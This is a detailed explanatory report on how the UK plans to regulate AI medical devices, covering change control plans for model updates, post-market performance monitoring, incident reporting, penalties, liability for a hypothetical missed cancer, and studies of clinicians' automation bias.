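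UK datasets contain few images of darker skin, which makes it difficult to collect more. Delegates heard that training a model to work reliably across groups may take about ten times as much data as the UK has. DeepX suggested that a plan agreed in advance could set out how a company would correct such a weakness as data became available. The company might use images from abroad or artificial ones, though delegates warned that artificial images could amplify bias.

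A version could also score well by luck. A company could train 20 versions each quarter and release whichever scored best on the same images, even if it was no better than the others. The plan could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or by keeping a second set of images for a final test. The test images also need replacing as cameras and patients change, but new images alter the standard that the approved body accepted. Delegates wanted guidance on how to handle this.

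Comparing each update with the approved version also limits how far small losses can add up. If the plan instead allowed each quarterly update to lower sensitivity by one percentage point from the previous version, sensitivity could fall from 95% to 87% in two years without any update breaking the rules. The program would then miss 130 of every 1,000 cancers, up from 50. Delegates strongly agreed that plans should track this kind of cumulative change but did not settle how many small updates add up to a new device.

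### How the US scheme works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A company usually submits its plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the two together.

Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a company should submit a description of its planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment. In the protocol, the company has to explain how it will manage its data, retrain the model, evaluate the results and deliver the update. The company can then make those changes without a new application and keep the evidence in its own quality records. If it departs from the plan in a way that would normally require a new application, it has to submit one.

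An early case was Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and its maker used a plan to cover future changes. Other companies, many of them in medical imaging, have since obtained their own plans.

These authorisations show that a regulator can review plans as part of its normal work. They are much weaker evidence that patients benefit, because the FDA does not publish a running record of the updates companies make under their plans or how those updates perform. Outsiders can see that a company has permission to retrain its model, but often cannot tell whether it has done so.

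### What the Commission recommended and what the MHRA has drafted

An MHRA official presented these plans to the Commission in March 2026, along with feedback from manufacturers. According to the MHRA's minutes, commissioners asked what performance data regulators would see and whether one plan could cover a whole category of technology. A shared plan could save small firms a lot of work, but it could hardly set the same limits for a program that starts at 95% sensitivity and one that starts at 85%. Commissioners agreed that the MHRA needed to consider how to build post-market surveillance into the plans.

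The Commission argued in its report that AI models need "ongoing upkeep and timely updating" to stay safe and effective. It wanted the MHRA to provide clear ways to manage and authorise changes in advance, as HTN reported.

By then the MHRA had drafted regulations (8 May 2026) that would let a company make the changes in its plan without full re-certification, once an approved body had approved the plan. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) predicted that the regulations would pass in December 2026 and take effect in June 2027, if Parliament agreed. Until they take effect, the MHRA supports the use of plans, but the 2002 Regulations do not formally provide for them.

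Under the draft, several approved bodies would share the work of reviewing and approving plans in Great Britain, whereas the FDA handles every American plan itself. Two approved bodies could set different limits for similar skin-cancer programs unless the MHRA gave them detailed guidance.

The new route may also help fewer products than the Commission suggests. Latham & Watkins expect most medical software to stay in Class I under the draft, and the maker of a Class I device has no approved-body certificate to renew after an update. Companies that sell in Britain with a CE mark would still have to satisfy EU rules on changes, so a British plan alone would not speed up their updates. The route would mainly help makers of higher-risk software with a UKCA mark.

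In October the MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on a new approach to managing changes to AI devices, but it had not appeared by 5 December. The MHRA's report on the second phase of AI Airlock recommended guidance on the contents and limits of a plan, and on when a change to an AI device is significant. Workshop delegates also asked for templates, worked examples and advice on which updates a company must announce to users.

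The MHRA has international guidance to build on. The trade association ABHI's *Regulatory Round Up Oct Nov 2025* (2025) noted that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, had published guidance on these plans. Delegates wanted the British version to match international practice so that companies would not have to write a separate plan for each country.

### Language models and other companies' models

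The Bristol company can test its program thoroughly because it can give only two results for each mole. A program that summarises patients' notes can fail in many more ways. It might invent a diagnosis, omit an allergy or give too much weight to an old complaint, and it can produce different summaries from the same notes.

Suppose such a program omits a penicillin allergy once in every 200 summaries. If the company tested it on 100 records of patients with the allergy, there would be about a 60% chance of finding no omissions. Summarising each record ten times would reduce that chance to under 1%, if the errors were independent. But repeated testing helps only with errors that the company has thought to look for. A new model might never omit an allergy but confuse a patient's illnesses with her mother's, an error that no limit in the plan covers.

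NHS England explored these problems with its tool for summarising hospital stays. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes how the team considered whether a plan could cover new instructions to the model, or even a switch from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4.6. In its tests, the team used surveillance data to trigger planned changes and to check the results. It concluded that plans and surveillance could work well together if the plan had robust tests and the surveillance data were reliable. The tests used artificial data in a sandbox, so they show that the procedure is workable but not that it would catch a dangerous update in a hospital.

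Workshop delegates were more cautious about switching models. They thought a plan could probably cover small changes to the instructions but would usually not cover a new version of the underlying model. Adding trusted documents for the model to consult might improve the product but would still need a structured evaluation.

This caution is reasonable, since a new model can change every answer the product gives. But Claude 3.7 and 4.6 came out about a year apart, and a company that needed a full reassessment for each switch might keep hospitals on an older model that makes more mistakes. Some delegates thought even significant changes could get a lighter review. For a new model, an approved body might check the results of tests it had already agreed with the company, instead of reassessing the whole product.

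The device maker may not control when the underlying model changes. Many companies pay to use a model that runs on its developer's computers, and delegates worried that device makers could not clearly see changes to such models. A change control plan is little help here because it covers changes that the device maker intends to make. A doctor might be the first to notice an unannounced change, because the summaries read differently.

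A device maker can reduce this risk by choosing a supplier that offers fixed versions and gives notice before withdrawing them. It can also run the same set of test records every day to detect unexpected changes. Running a downloadable model on its own computers would give it full control over updates, though the best model for the job may not be downloadable.

Suppliers eventually withdraw fixed versions of their models. If a supplier gives six months' notice and the reassessment takes nine, hospitals could lose the product for three months. The device maker also could not go back to the old model if the new one proved unsafe. Delegates wanted plans to specify when a company would return to an earlier version, or to no AI at all, but they doubted that hospitals could always manage without the software.

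## Monitoring, incident reporting and penalties

A change control plan covers only the updates a company intends to make. A device's performance can also decline without any change to its code, because the conditions around it have changed. For example, a hospital's upgraded records system might send blood results in different units, or a screening campaign might bring in patients whose tumours are smaller and harder to see. According to the MHRA's report of the workshop on device updates, delegates warned that a decline may emerge only when a device is used with patients and routines that differ from its test conditions.

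Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, tracked this kind of decline. They built seven models to predict which patients would develop a kidney injury in hospital, using 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, and tested them on nine later years of admissions. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk itself. A hospital that treated everyone above a fixed level of risk would therefore have treated more and more people unnecessarily. Traditional statistical models drifted further than the machine-learning ones, so the problem is not limited to AI.

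A model may also fall short of its maker's figures in a particular hospital from the start. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The program raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while its maker had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

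Recalls are a cruder measure of decline, because a device that gets worse unobserved may never be recalled. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA, the US regulator, with its recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6%). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Recalls this early suggest that testing before sale missed faults, more than that the devices slowly declined. None of these studies shows how often the performance of AI devices declines in the NHS.

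### What the Commission recommended

According to HTN, the Commission called for more regular performance reports on AI devices, better information sharing, improvements to the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, and processes for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (Flashman, 2026) describes the overall shift as a rebalancing of evidence towards the period after sale.

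Manufacturers' existing duties centre on incidents, and they must report serious ones and significant rises in their number. The new route would also let them report a decline in a program's performance before they can point to any patient who came to harm. For example, a company might notice that radiologists have begun to overrule its program more often, or that the program now rejects more images as unreadable. HTN describes the processes as "allowing" manufacturers to report, which does not make clear whether they would have to.

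It is also unclear how continuous the monitoring would be. *Tougher UK penalties proposed for AI health firms over safety breaches*, a Press Association report (Coates, 2026), contrasts "continuous" monitoring with checks at regular intervals, while HTN mentions more regular reports. The two accounts are compatible if the software logs its activity continuously and the company summarises the results monthly or quarterly. According to the Commission's *Research Engagement Report*, companies at the techUK roundtable favoured something similar, with logging built into the product and signals of how much clinicians rely on it.

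### Why one hospital would struggle to notice a decline

If a hospital runs 1,000 scans a month through a program and 2% of the patients have the disease, there are 20 true cases a month. The program misses an average of one a month if it catches 95% of them, and three if its sensitivity falls to 85%.

The number of misses varies by chance from month to month, so the hospital needs a rule for when to investigate. If it investigated whenever there were four or more misses in a month, a program still working at 95% would set off a false alarm about once in five years. After the fall to 85%, the rule would have a 35% chance of triggering an investigation each month, so the hospital would typically notice within about three months.

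That would be quite good, but it assumes the hospital learns of every miss immediately. A missed tumour is usually discovered when the patient returns with symptoms, perhaps a year later. Checking a sample of scans by hand doesn't help much. At 85% sensitivity, the three misses are among roughly 900 scans that the program has cleared, so a radiologist who rechecked 100 of them a month would find about one miss every three months.

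The table assumes that hospitals promptly learn of one in three misses. It compares a single hospital with 20 similar hospitals that pool their figures, using rules with similarly low false-alarm rates.

| | One hospital | 20 hospitals together |
|---|---|---|
| True cases a month | 20 | 400 |
| Average known misses a month at 95% sensitivity | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Average known misses a month at 85% sensitivity | 1 | 20 |
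| Investigate if known misses in a month reach | 3 | 15 |
| False alarms at 95% sensitivity | Once in about 20 years | Once in about 24 years |
| Chance of noticing the fall in any one month | 8% | 90% |

The single hospital would typically take about a year to notice, while the group would probably notice in the first month. The delay matters because, over two years, two extra misses a month would add up to 48 missed patients at one hospital and 960 across 20 hospitals. Two years is the current interval between safety reports for a Class IIa device.

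Pooling works this well only if the program gets worse at every hospital, as it might after a bad update. If new scanners made it worse at just one hospital, the group's average would rise only from 6.7 known misses to 7.3, which would not trigger an alarm. Someone therefore has to compare the hospitals' results as well as pool them.

Hospitals can also watch for signs that appear sooner than missed cases. Workshop delegates suggested tracking how long clinicians spend reviewing the software's output and how often they send feedback, since a fall in either might mean they have stopped checking carefully. The delegates warned that such figures need cautious interpretation, because clinicians may have become faster with practice.

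Predictive programs are even harder to monitor because staff act on the predictions. If a program warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and nurses prevent it, the record shows a warning but no emergency, so a program that saves lives can appear to raise too many false alarms.

### Performance in small groups of patients

HTN reports that the Commission treated health equity as a critical part of a device's safety and performance. In the foreword to the Commission's report, published by the MHRA, Denniston and Hughes go further and ask readers to consider whether each recommendation narrows or widens inequalities. For monitoring, this could mean that a decline in a device's performance for one group counts as a safety problem even when the overall figures look good.

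As with the skin-cancer program, overall figures can hide such a decline. Suppose that in the example, one true case in 20 comes from a particular ethnic group, and the program's sensitivity for that group falls from 95% to 70%. Even if hospitals knew of every miss, each hospital's average would rise only from 1 miss a month to 1.25. The total across all 20 hospitals would rise from 20 to 25, which is well within normal monthly variation.

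But the 20 hospitals together see 20 cases a month from this group, and the misses among them would rise from one to six. Investigating whenever there are five or more misses in a month would catch the decline in about three months out of four. If there were no decline, this rule would produce a false alarm only about once in 30 years. Applying it to 20 separate groups would produce one roughly every 18 months, which still seems acceptable.

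This depends on hospitals recording age, sex, ethnicity and other characteristics accurately and in the same way. It also raises a privacy problem, since a patient is easier to identify in a group of five than in a group of 400. According to the MHRA's summary, respondents to the call for evidence wanted to ensure that surveillance did not give manufacturers inappropriate access to confidential records.

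For very rare conditions, even national data may include too few cases. Workshop delegates discussed this with the makers of Eye2Gene, the tool for genetic eye disease. Any one clinic sees few suitable patients, and the genetic test that would confirm or refute the program's answer can take a long time. Delegates thought companies should build the monitoring system and choose its warning signs before hospitals start using such a device. Pooling data with other countries might help too, though differences in scanners and patients would make the figures harder to compare.

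### The Yellow Card scheme

The Yellow Card scheme began in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, as a way for doctors to report suspected side effects of medicines. It now also covers medical devices, including AI, and both patients and professionals can report suspected problems through an online form or an app. The MHRA looks for patterns across the reports, can ask the manufacturer to investigate, and can warn hospitals and the public. Manufacturers report incidents to the MHRA separately.

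The scheme relies on a person noticing that something has gone wrong and suspecting the product. This works fairly well for a rash after a new tablet, or for software that crashes or invents a diagnosis, but badly for a missed tumour, because the patient goes home reassured and the doctor has no reason to fill in a form. Reports from individuals are therefore unlikely to reveal a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85%, however simple the form becomes.

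Many problems that staff do notice also go unreported. Healthcare professionals who responded to the call for evidence blamed heavy workloads for under-reporting of safety incidents in general. One professional asked for a central system that "mirrors the MHRA Yellow Card system" to collect reports of misdiagnoses, invented answers and wrong treatment recommendations. The Yellow Card scheme can already take such reports about AI devices, so better publicity might meet part of this demand more cheaply than a second scheme. Respondents also wanted guidance on what is worth reporting.

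Companies at the techUK roundtable thought the scheme suited AI poorly because it is designed for conventional products. They proposed building reporting into patients' electronic records. A doctor who noticed an error could then press a button, and the system could attach the software's version, its output and the time, which a busy doctor is unlikely to look up. The companies also thought reports from clinicians would never be enough without automatic data from the software.

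The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the bodies that regulate health professionals, wants reports to separate faults in the product from problems in how people use it, such as too little training or a misunderstood output. A fault calls for action against the manufacturer, while misuse may call for training or a change in professional standards. Many incidents will involve both, so the reporting form would need room for more than one cause. For example, a doctor might accept a wrong dose both because they are tired and because the program displays it in the same green as a verified one.

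To interpret incident reports, the MHRA also needs to know how many times people have used the product. Ten reports about a program that has read a million scans may be less worrying than three reports about one that has read 500. The MHRA could get this number from the regular performance reports that the Commission wants, which is a good reason to analyse them together with the incident reports.

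In its strategy to 2030, the MHRA promises to simplify Yellow Card reporting, according to Marshall (2026) in *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information*. The agency also plans to use AI to spot safety problems earlier, although that commitment concerns medicines.

### Who would collect the data, and who would see them

Published accounts of the recommendations do not name a single body to collect performance data. The table shows who holds each kind of information now and what the Commission's proposals could change.

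| Information | Who holds it first | Who else sees it now | What could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software produced, and which version | The manufacturer, the hospital or both, depending on where the software runs | Depends on the contract | Regulators could identify the devices and versions in use |
| Whether the output was correct | The hospital, from later tests and diagnoses | Often nobody | Better information sharing, by a route not yet settled |
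| Regular safety reports | The manufacturer | The approved body for Class IIa and above, and the MHRA on request | More regular performance reports, with recipients not yet settled |
| Incident reports | Staff, patients and manufacturers | The MHRA | Easier reporting, and faster warnings to hospitals and the public |

The first two rows are the hardest to combine. A manufacturer may know that its program cleared 980 scans last month, but only the hospitals know which of those patients later turned out to have cancer. Calculating sensitivity requires both pieces of information for the same patients. Participants at the techUK roundtable said that fragmented systems already limit what organisations can learn from each other.

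Each hospital could match the software's results to later diagnoses itself and share only monthly counts of true cases and misses, broken down by software version and patient group. These counts are enough for all the calculations above, so hospitals would not necessarily have to hand over patients' records. An NHS body or the MHRA could add them up, which would keep the manufacturer from being the only judge of its own product. Very small counts would still need protection, because a single case in a small group might identify a patient.

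Coates reports that the proposals would give healthcare providers and the public early warnings about possible safety problems sooner. These warnings will sometimes be wrong, and a hospital that switches off a good program because of one may miss cancers that the program would have found. Including the number of cases each warning is based on and the versions it covers could reduce this risk.

### Fines and the MHRA's other powers

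The MHRA already has considerable powers over devices on the market. Under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, it can serve a notice ordering a company to correct a breach of the rules, suspend the supply of a product, restrict a product for safety reasons, or provide information. A company that ignores a notice commits a crime punishable by a fine or a prison sentence.

These powers are poorly suited to some kinds of misconduct. Suppose a manufacturer repeatedly sends its safety reports six months late, but its program seems to work. Suspending the program would harm the hospitals that rely on it, and a prosecution would be slow and expensive for the MHRA. If the agency could impose a fine itself, it could penalise the company and leave the program in use. The 2021 Act already outlines a scheme for financial penalties without prosecution. Parliament has therefore accepted the principle,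 and the Commission's proposal may be more about putting it into practice.

The Commission recommended stronger enforcement, including fines for manufacturers that fail to comply with legal requirements. Coates describes the penalties as applying to companies that break the rules and put patients at risk, whereas HTN mentions only the failure to comply. The difference would matter to a manufacturer that filed reports late, which might argue that nobody had been in danger. Neither account gives an amount. A fixed fine of £50,000 could close a company with six employees but have little effect on a multinational, so fines linked to turnover would probably deter large firms better.

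Fines could also discourage monitoring and reporting. If a company expects a penalty whenever its program's performance falls, it has a reason not to check, and few companies would use the new route for reporting declines. The MHRA could avoid this by fining companies for failing to monitor or report, and by counting a prompt report in their favour. A program's performance can fall through no fault of the manufacturer, for example because a hospital bought new scanners.

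The fines would apply only to manufacturers, although hospitals hold much of the information needed for monitoring. A company cannot report misses that no hospital has told it about. Penalties for poor monitoring would therefore be fair only if contracts or regulations also required hospitals to supply the data.

Neither HTN nor Coates mentions a breach that the MHRA found but could not deal with. Such examples would strengthen the case for tougher powers. The example of late reports shows why fines could be useful in principle, but how often the MHRA would need them is unknown.

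### Staff, data systems and money

Hospitals may not be able to monitor AI products and report incidents. Professional bodies told the Commission that staff have limited means of recording incidents and near misses, struggle to track a product's performance over time, and lack the resources for continuous oversight. In the MHRA's announcement of the report, Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said "the real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to use and monitor AI safely at the scale needed.

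The task is modest for one product. The hospital in the example would have to confirm about 20 true cases a month and look for any the program had missed. A large trust, however, might have 30 AI products, each with its own supplier, log format and way of checking whether it was right. Software can do much of the counting, but a clinician may still have to decide whether a shadow on an old scan was a tumour the program should have marked.

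The money announced so far covers only a small part of this. The three years of AI Airlock funding that the MHRA confirmed in October will help show which monitoring methods work on a few products, but will not pay for analysts in every hospital. The MHRA will need to keep growing, as Tallon told the House of Lords committee. A roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027.

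A shared national service would probably cost less than 30 separate systems in every trust, and manufacturers could pay for part of it through a fee. Companies would presumably raise their prices to recover the fee, so the NHS would still bear some of the cost. If money were still short, the NHS could begin with products that read many scans and can miss serious disease, because a fall in their sensitivity would harm the most people before anyone noticed.

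## Who is responsible when AI is used in care

The monitoring the Commission wants requires hospitals to supply results that only they hold, but device law places its duties on manufacturers. The Commission therefore recommended a "shared-responsibility model", in which healthcare providers, professionals, regulators and national bodies would each have duties alongside the manufacturer.

Respondents to the call for evidence broadly agreed that no single person or institution should be accountable for everything. According to the MHRA's summary, they disagreed about who should be liable when AI harms a patient. Some chose the professional who used it, some the provider that deployed it, and others the manufacturer. The Commission's model mainly sets out who should do what, and largely leaves existing law to determine who should compensate a harmed patient.

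### Who would do what

One industry organisation suggested in its response that responsibility should depend on "who controls what". The Commission's plan broadly follows that principle. The Leeds company's X-ray reader might, for example, be less accurate on images from an older make of X-ray machine. The table draws on HTN's account of the recommendations and the MHRA's summary of what they mean for each group. The examples in the last column are invented.

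| Group | Main duties under the plan | What this could mean for the X-ray reader |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Design for real users, agree risk controls with buyers, report on performance | Warn hospitals about the older machines |
| Providers | Check that they are ready, control risks locally, share what they learn | Keep images from those machines out of the reader |
| Professionals | Use their own judgement, give feedback, report problems | Study the image as well as the software's result, and report misses |
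| Regulators | Set clear rules, share warnings, penalise manufacturers that break the law | Notice the same fault at several hospitals and alert the rest |
| National bodies | Build the readiness toolbox, bring organisations together on redress | Give hospitals a checklist for setting up X-ray readers |

Each group relies on the others. The hospital, for example, can't exclude the older machines if the company never mentions them.

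### Contracts, readiness and training

The Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and providers to state the risk controls and regulatory commitments each side accepts. It hopes this will stop frontline staff from carrying all the responsibility once a device is in use. The Leeds company might promise 30 days' notice of every update and a list of known weaknesses. In return, the hospital might promise to recheck a sample of cleared X-rays and send the company monthly counts of missed cancers.

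English contract law already allows such terms. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, contract law has no special difficulty with AI, and the parties can divide risks and limit their liability as they wish. But a powerful supplier can use the same freedom to pass its risks to the buyer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large AI developers have "far too much freedom" to do this, although the organisations that deploy AI are often less able to identify or prevent harm.

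A large hospital trust may have lawyers who can negotiate with a supplier, but a GP practice with five doctors will probably accept the supplier's standard terms. Pulse's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS* reports that NHS England has warned practices they "may still be liable" for negligence claims involving AI note-takers. A national model contract would help small practices more than the freedom to write their own.

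The Commission also wants the Department of Health and Social Care and the devolved health departments to develop an AI readiness toolbox. Providers would use it to judge whether they are ready for a particular product, which risk controls they need and who should oversee them. The toolbox would cover continuing use as well as installation. Providers would share their approaches and in return get access to a repository of emerging practice.

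If a hospital in Hull discovered the problem with the older X-ray machines, for example, a hospital in Exeter could read about it before buying the software. But a hospital that has missed several cancers may be reluctant to describe how it happened, so the repository could end up containing mostly successes. Letting hospitals submit failures anonymously might help.

The plan also includes training. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published guidance on AI and liability to complement the Commission's report. It advises hospitals to teach staff how to use an AI tool and what its limitations are, and to keep records of that training in case of a claim.

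### Designing for tired and busy users

The Commission recommended that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors, which concern how people use equipment in practice. The guidance would cover development, design and testing, according to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) by HSSIB, which investigates patient safety problems in England.

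If the X-ray reader displays "normal" on the screen, a radiologist might not look further, while "no suspicious area marked" describes only what the software did. To find out which wording works, the company would have to test the software with radiologists who are interrupted and behind schedule, as well as with volunteers in a quiet room.

### A missed cancer

Suppose a 62-year-old woman in Sheffield sees her GP in March about a cough that won't clear, and the GP sends her for a chest X-ray. The hospital has one of the older machines. The Leeds company's reader marks nothing and gives a 1% probability of cancer. The radiologist sees this result first, glances at the image and reports it as normal. In November the woman coughs up blood, and a CT scan finds a lung tumour that has spread. Doctors looking back at the March X-ray can see a shadow in the same place.

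Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes a very similar hypothetical case. The organisation argues that the radiologist and the manufacturer should both be liable, but fears that under current law the radiologist could be held wholly liable.

The woman has four main options.

| Claim | What she would need to show | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Against the hospital trust, for the radiologist's negligence | No responsible body of radiologists would support how the radiologist read the X-ray | The shadow may be faint, and is easier to see once everyone knows where the tumour is |
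| Against the trust, for its own negligence | The trust was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the software, or in training staff | The trust may have poor records of warnings and software versions |
| Against the Leeds company, in negligence | The company was careless in developing, testing or updating the software, or failed to warn about the older machines | Most of the evidence is inside the company |
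| Against the Leeds company, in product liability | The software is a "product" and was defective | Software supplied on its own probably isn't a product in law |

The first claim looks strongest. Two court cases, *Bolam* and *Bolitho*, set the standard for doctors. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what the doctor did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. Few radiologists would defend a mere glance at an X-ray. But if the radiologist had studied the image carefully and the shadow was faint, experts might well support them.

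An NHS trust is liable for its employees' negligence, and NHS Resolution's indemnity scheme covers the claim. NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the treating organisation far more often than the developer. NHS radiologists who fear becoming a "liability sink" for AI errors are therefore usually worried less about paying damages than about being blamed, facing a complaint to the General Medical Council or losing their job. Clinicians in private practice need their own indemnity cover.

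### The Taskforce's statement on AI harms

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published the final text of its statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026, although a September newsletter from Browne Jacobson still described it as forthcoming. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) covers harm that nobody caused deliberately and concludes that existing law can deal with most such cases. The statement doesn't bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya expects it to be persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

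AI is not a legal person, so the trust can't be liable for the software as it would be for an employee. But the statement still helps the woman, because a hospital's duty to its patients is "non-delegable", meaning that the hospital remains responsible even when it gives part of the work to someone else. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports the Taskforce's example, in which an NHS trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect in a diagnostic tool.

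Liability is less clear if nobody was careless. Suppose the radiologist read the image properly, the trust set up the software well, and the company accurately stated that the software misses one cancer in 20. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Clyde & Co expects defendants to argue that a clinician who reasonably relied on a wrong output did not breach their duty of care, so the claim fails. Mishcon de Reya reads the taskforce's final statement to mean that the hospital would probably be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

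The two readings may be compatible. Judges have traditionally treated a non-delegable duty as a duty to ensure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care. On that view, the trust would be liable for a careless update by the Leeds company, but perhaps not for a miss that no amount of care would have prevented. NHS Resolution notes that the courts have not yet clarified the standard of care for AI.

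The Taskforce also thinks a radiologist could be negligent for not using AI that is good at finding tumours. Medical Protection thinks this could leave doctors open to criticism whether they reject the software's advice or follow it. The *Bolam* test gives them some protection, since responsible doctors can disagree about a tool, but that protection may shrink as using the tool becomes routine.

### Proving that the delay caused the harm

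Even with clear evidence of carelessness, the woman must show that it probably made a difference to her outcome. Suppose experts agree that treatment in March would have given her a 60% chance of surviving for ten years, and that the delay has cut this to 10%. If treated in March, she would probably have survived for ten years, so she can claim for the loss of those years.

If her chance of surviving ten years had been 40% in March, she would probably have died within that time anyway, and English law does not generally compensate patients for a lost chance of survival. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the country's highest court rejected the claim of a man whose chance of surviving ten years had fallen from 42% to 25% after a doctor's delay. The woman could still claim for extra pain, or for any extra time, short of ten years, that earlier treatment would probably have given her.

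The Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why courts could not use a more flexible test in some AI cases, asking whether a breach materially contributed to the damage. This could help where several careless acts combined, such as a bad software update and a hospital's failure to check it. It would be little help to a patient whose cancer was probably incurable when she had the X-ray.

Technical evidence may be hard to obtain too. The company may have updated its X-ray software several times by November, and nobody may be able to run the March version. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which version of a tool they were using at any time, and why clinicians followed or overrode its recommendations. A radiologist who reports 100 X-rays a day and takes 30 seconds to explain each decision would spend 50 minutes a day on explanations, so the software should probably record as much as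 possible automatically.

### The gap in product liability

A product liability claim should be easier for the woman, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not require her to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the Act generally covers only tangible products. Clyde & Co suggest that radiology equipment with built-in AI might qualify, while a chatbot that a clinician consults might not. Her right to claim under the Act could therefore depend on whether the hospital bought the software as part of a machine or downloaded it.

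She would also have to show that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. A single missed tumour would prove little if the manufacturer never promised that the software would find them all. Her case would be stronger if the software missed far more cancers on the older machines and the company gave no warning.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, called the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose" in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), partly because of AI. It opened a consultation on reform on 8 October 2026. Under the provisional proposals on its *Product liability* page, software and AI would count as products even when supplied digitally. In cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, a court could presume a defect unless the company proved otherwise. The final limit for claims, now ten years,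 could be 25 years where harm takes a long time to appear.

The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the final report is due late that year, so any new law is some way off. The law in Northern Ireland may change sooner. Medical Protection expects the EU's new product liability directive, which expressly covers software, to apply there from 9 December 2026. A patient in Northern Ireland might then have a claim against a software company where a patient in England would not.

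### What the recommendations would change for the patient

The recommendations could have prevented the missed diagnosis. A contract might have required the company to disclose the problem with the older machines, and the toolbox might have prompted the hospital to test the reader on its own equipment. If the cancer had still been missed, better records would have made it easier to find out why.

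They could also help the woman win a negligence claim, without any change to the legal test. Clyde & Co explain that courts look at relevant guidelines when deciding what a reasonable professional should have done. If the national toolbox told hospitals to recheck a sample of cleared X-rays and this hospital never did, her lawyers could compare its conduct with a written standard.

Contracts matter more to the trust than to the patient. If the trust pays her damages, it may be able to recover some of the money from the company under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. That works only if the company was also liable to her, which is doubtful if it was careful and its software isn't a product. The trust would avoid this problem if the company had agreed in the contract to reimburse it, provided the company has the money or insurance to pay.

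The Commission's only recommendation on redress was that the Department of Health and Social Care bring together health organisations from across the UK to make sure that patients have access to redress if their care "falls below what is reasonably expected". That wording is close to the test for negligence. It seems to leave out patients harmed by a software error when everyone acted reasonably, which is the kind of case the current law handles worst. New Zealand, by contrast, compensates many patients injured by treatment without requiring them to prove fault.

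Medical Protection was disappointed that the National Commission made no specific recommendation on product liability law. The organisation has an interest in the matter, since it would spend less on defending its members if manufacturers were liable for more claims. Its argument is still good, because the manufacturer is best placed to correct a fault in the software. The National Commission had a practical reason not to address the subject, as the Law Commission was already reviewing it.

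### Can clinicians catch the software's mistakes?

Radiologists are legally expected to check the software, and the public also wants a human to check it. Recent experiments suggest this check is less effective than it sounds.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested a situation very like the woman's. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They worked without AI the first time, then saw results they believed came from AI, 12 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When the supposed AI wrongly cleared an X-ray, the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% to as much as 33%. It was 20.7% in the session where boxes marked suspicious areas, so the display may matter. The researchers used only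 four wrongly cleared X-rays, so these figures are rough.

Experience seems to give partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms after showing them suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%.

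Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half could consult correct AI advice on six written cases, while the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of those cases. The doctors with correct advice scored 84.9% on average, against 73.3% for the others. The effect on the three flawed cases was probably larger than this gap, because both groups had correct advice on the other three.

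NHS Resolution wants clinicians to be able to interpret an AI recommendation, which might help them notice a bad one. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested AI explanations on 457 American clinicians. Their diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. Adding images that showed which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model recovered only 2.3 points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

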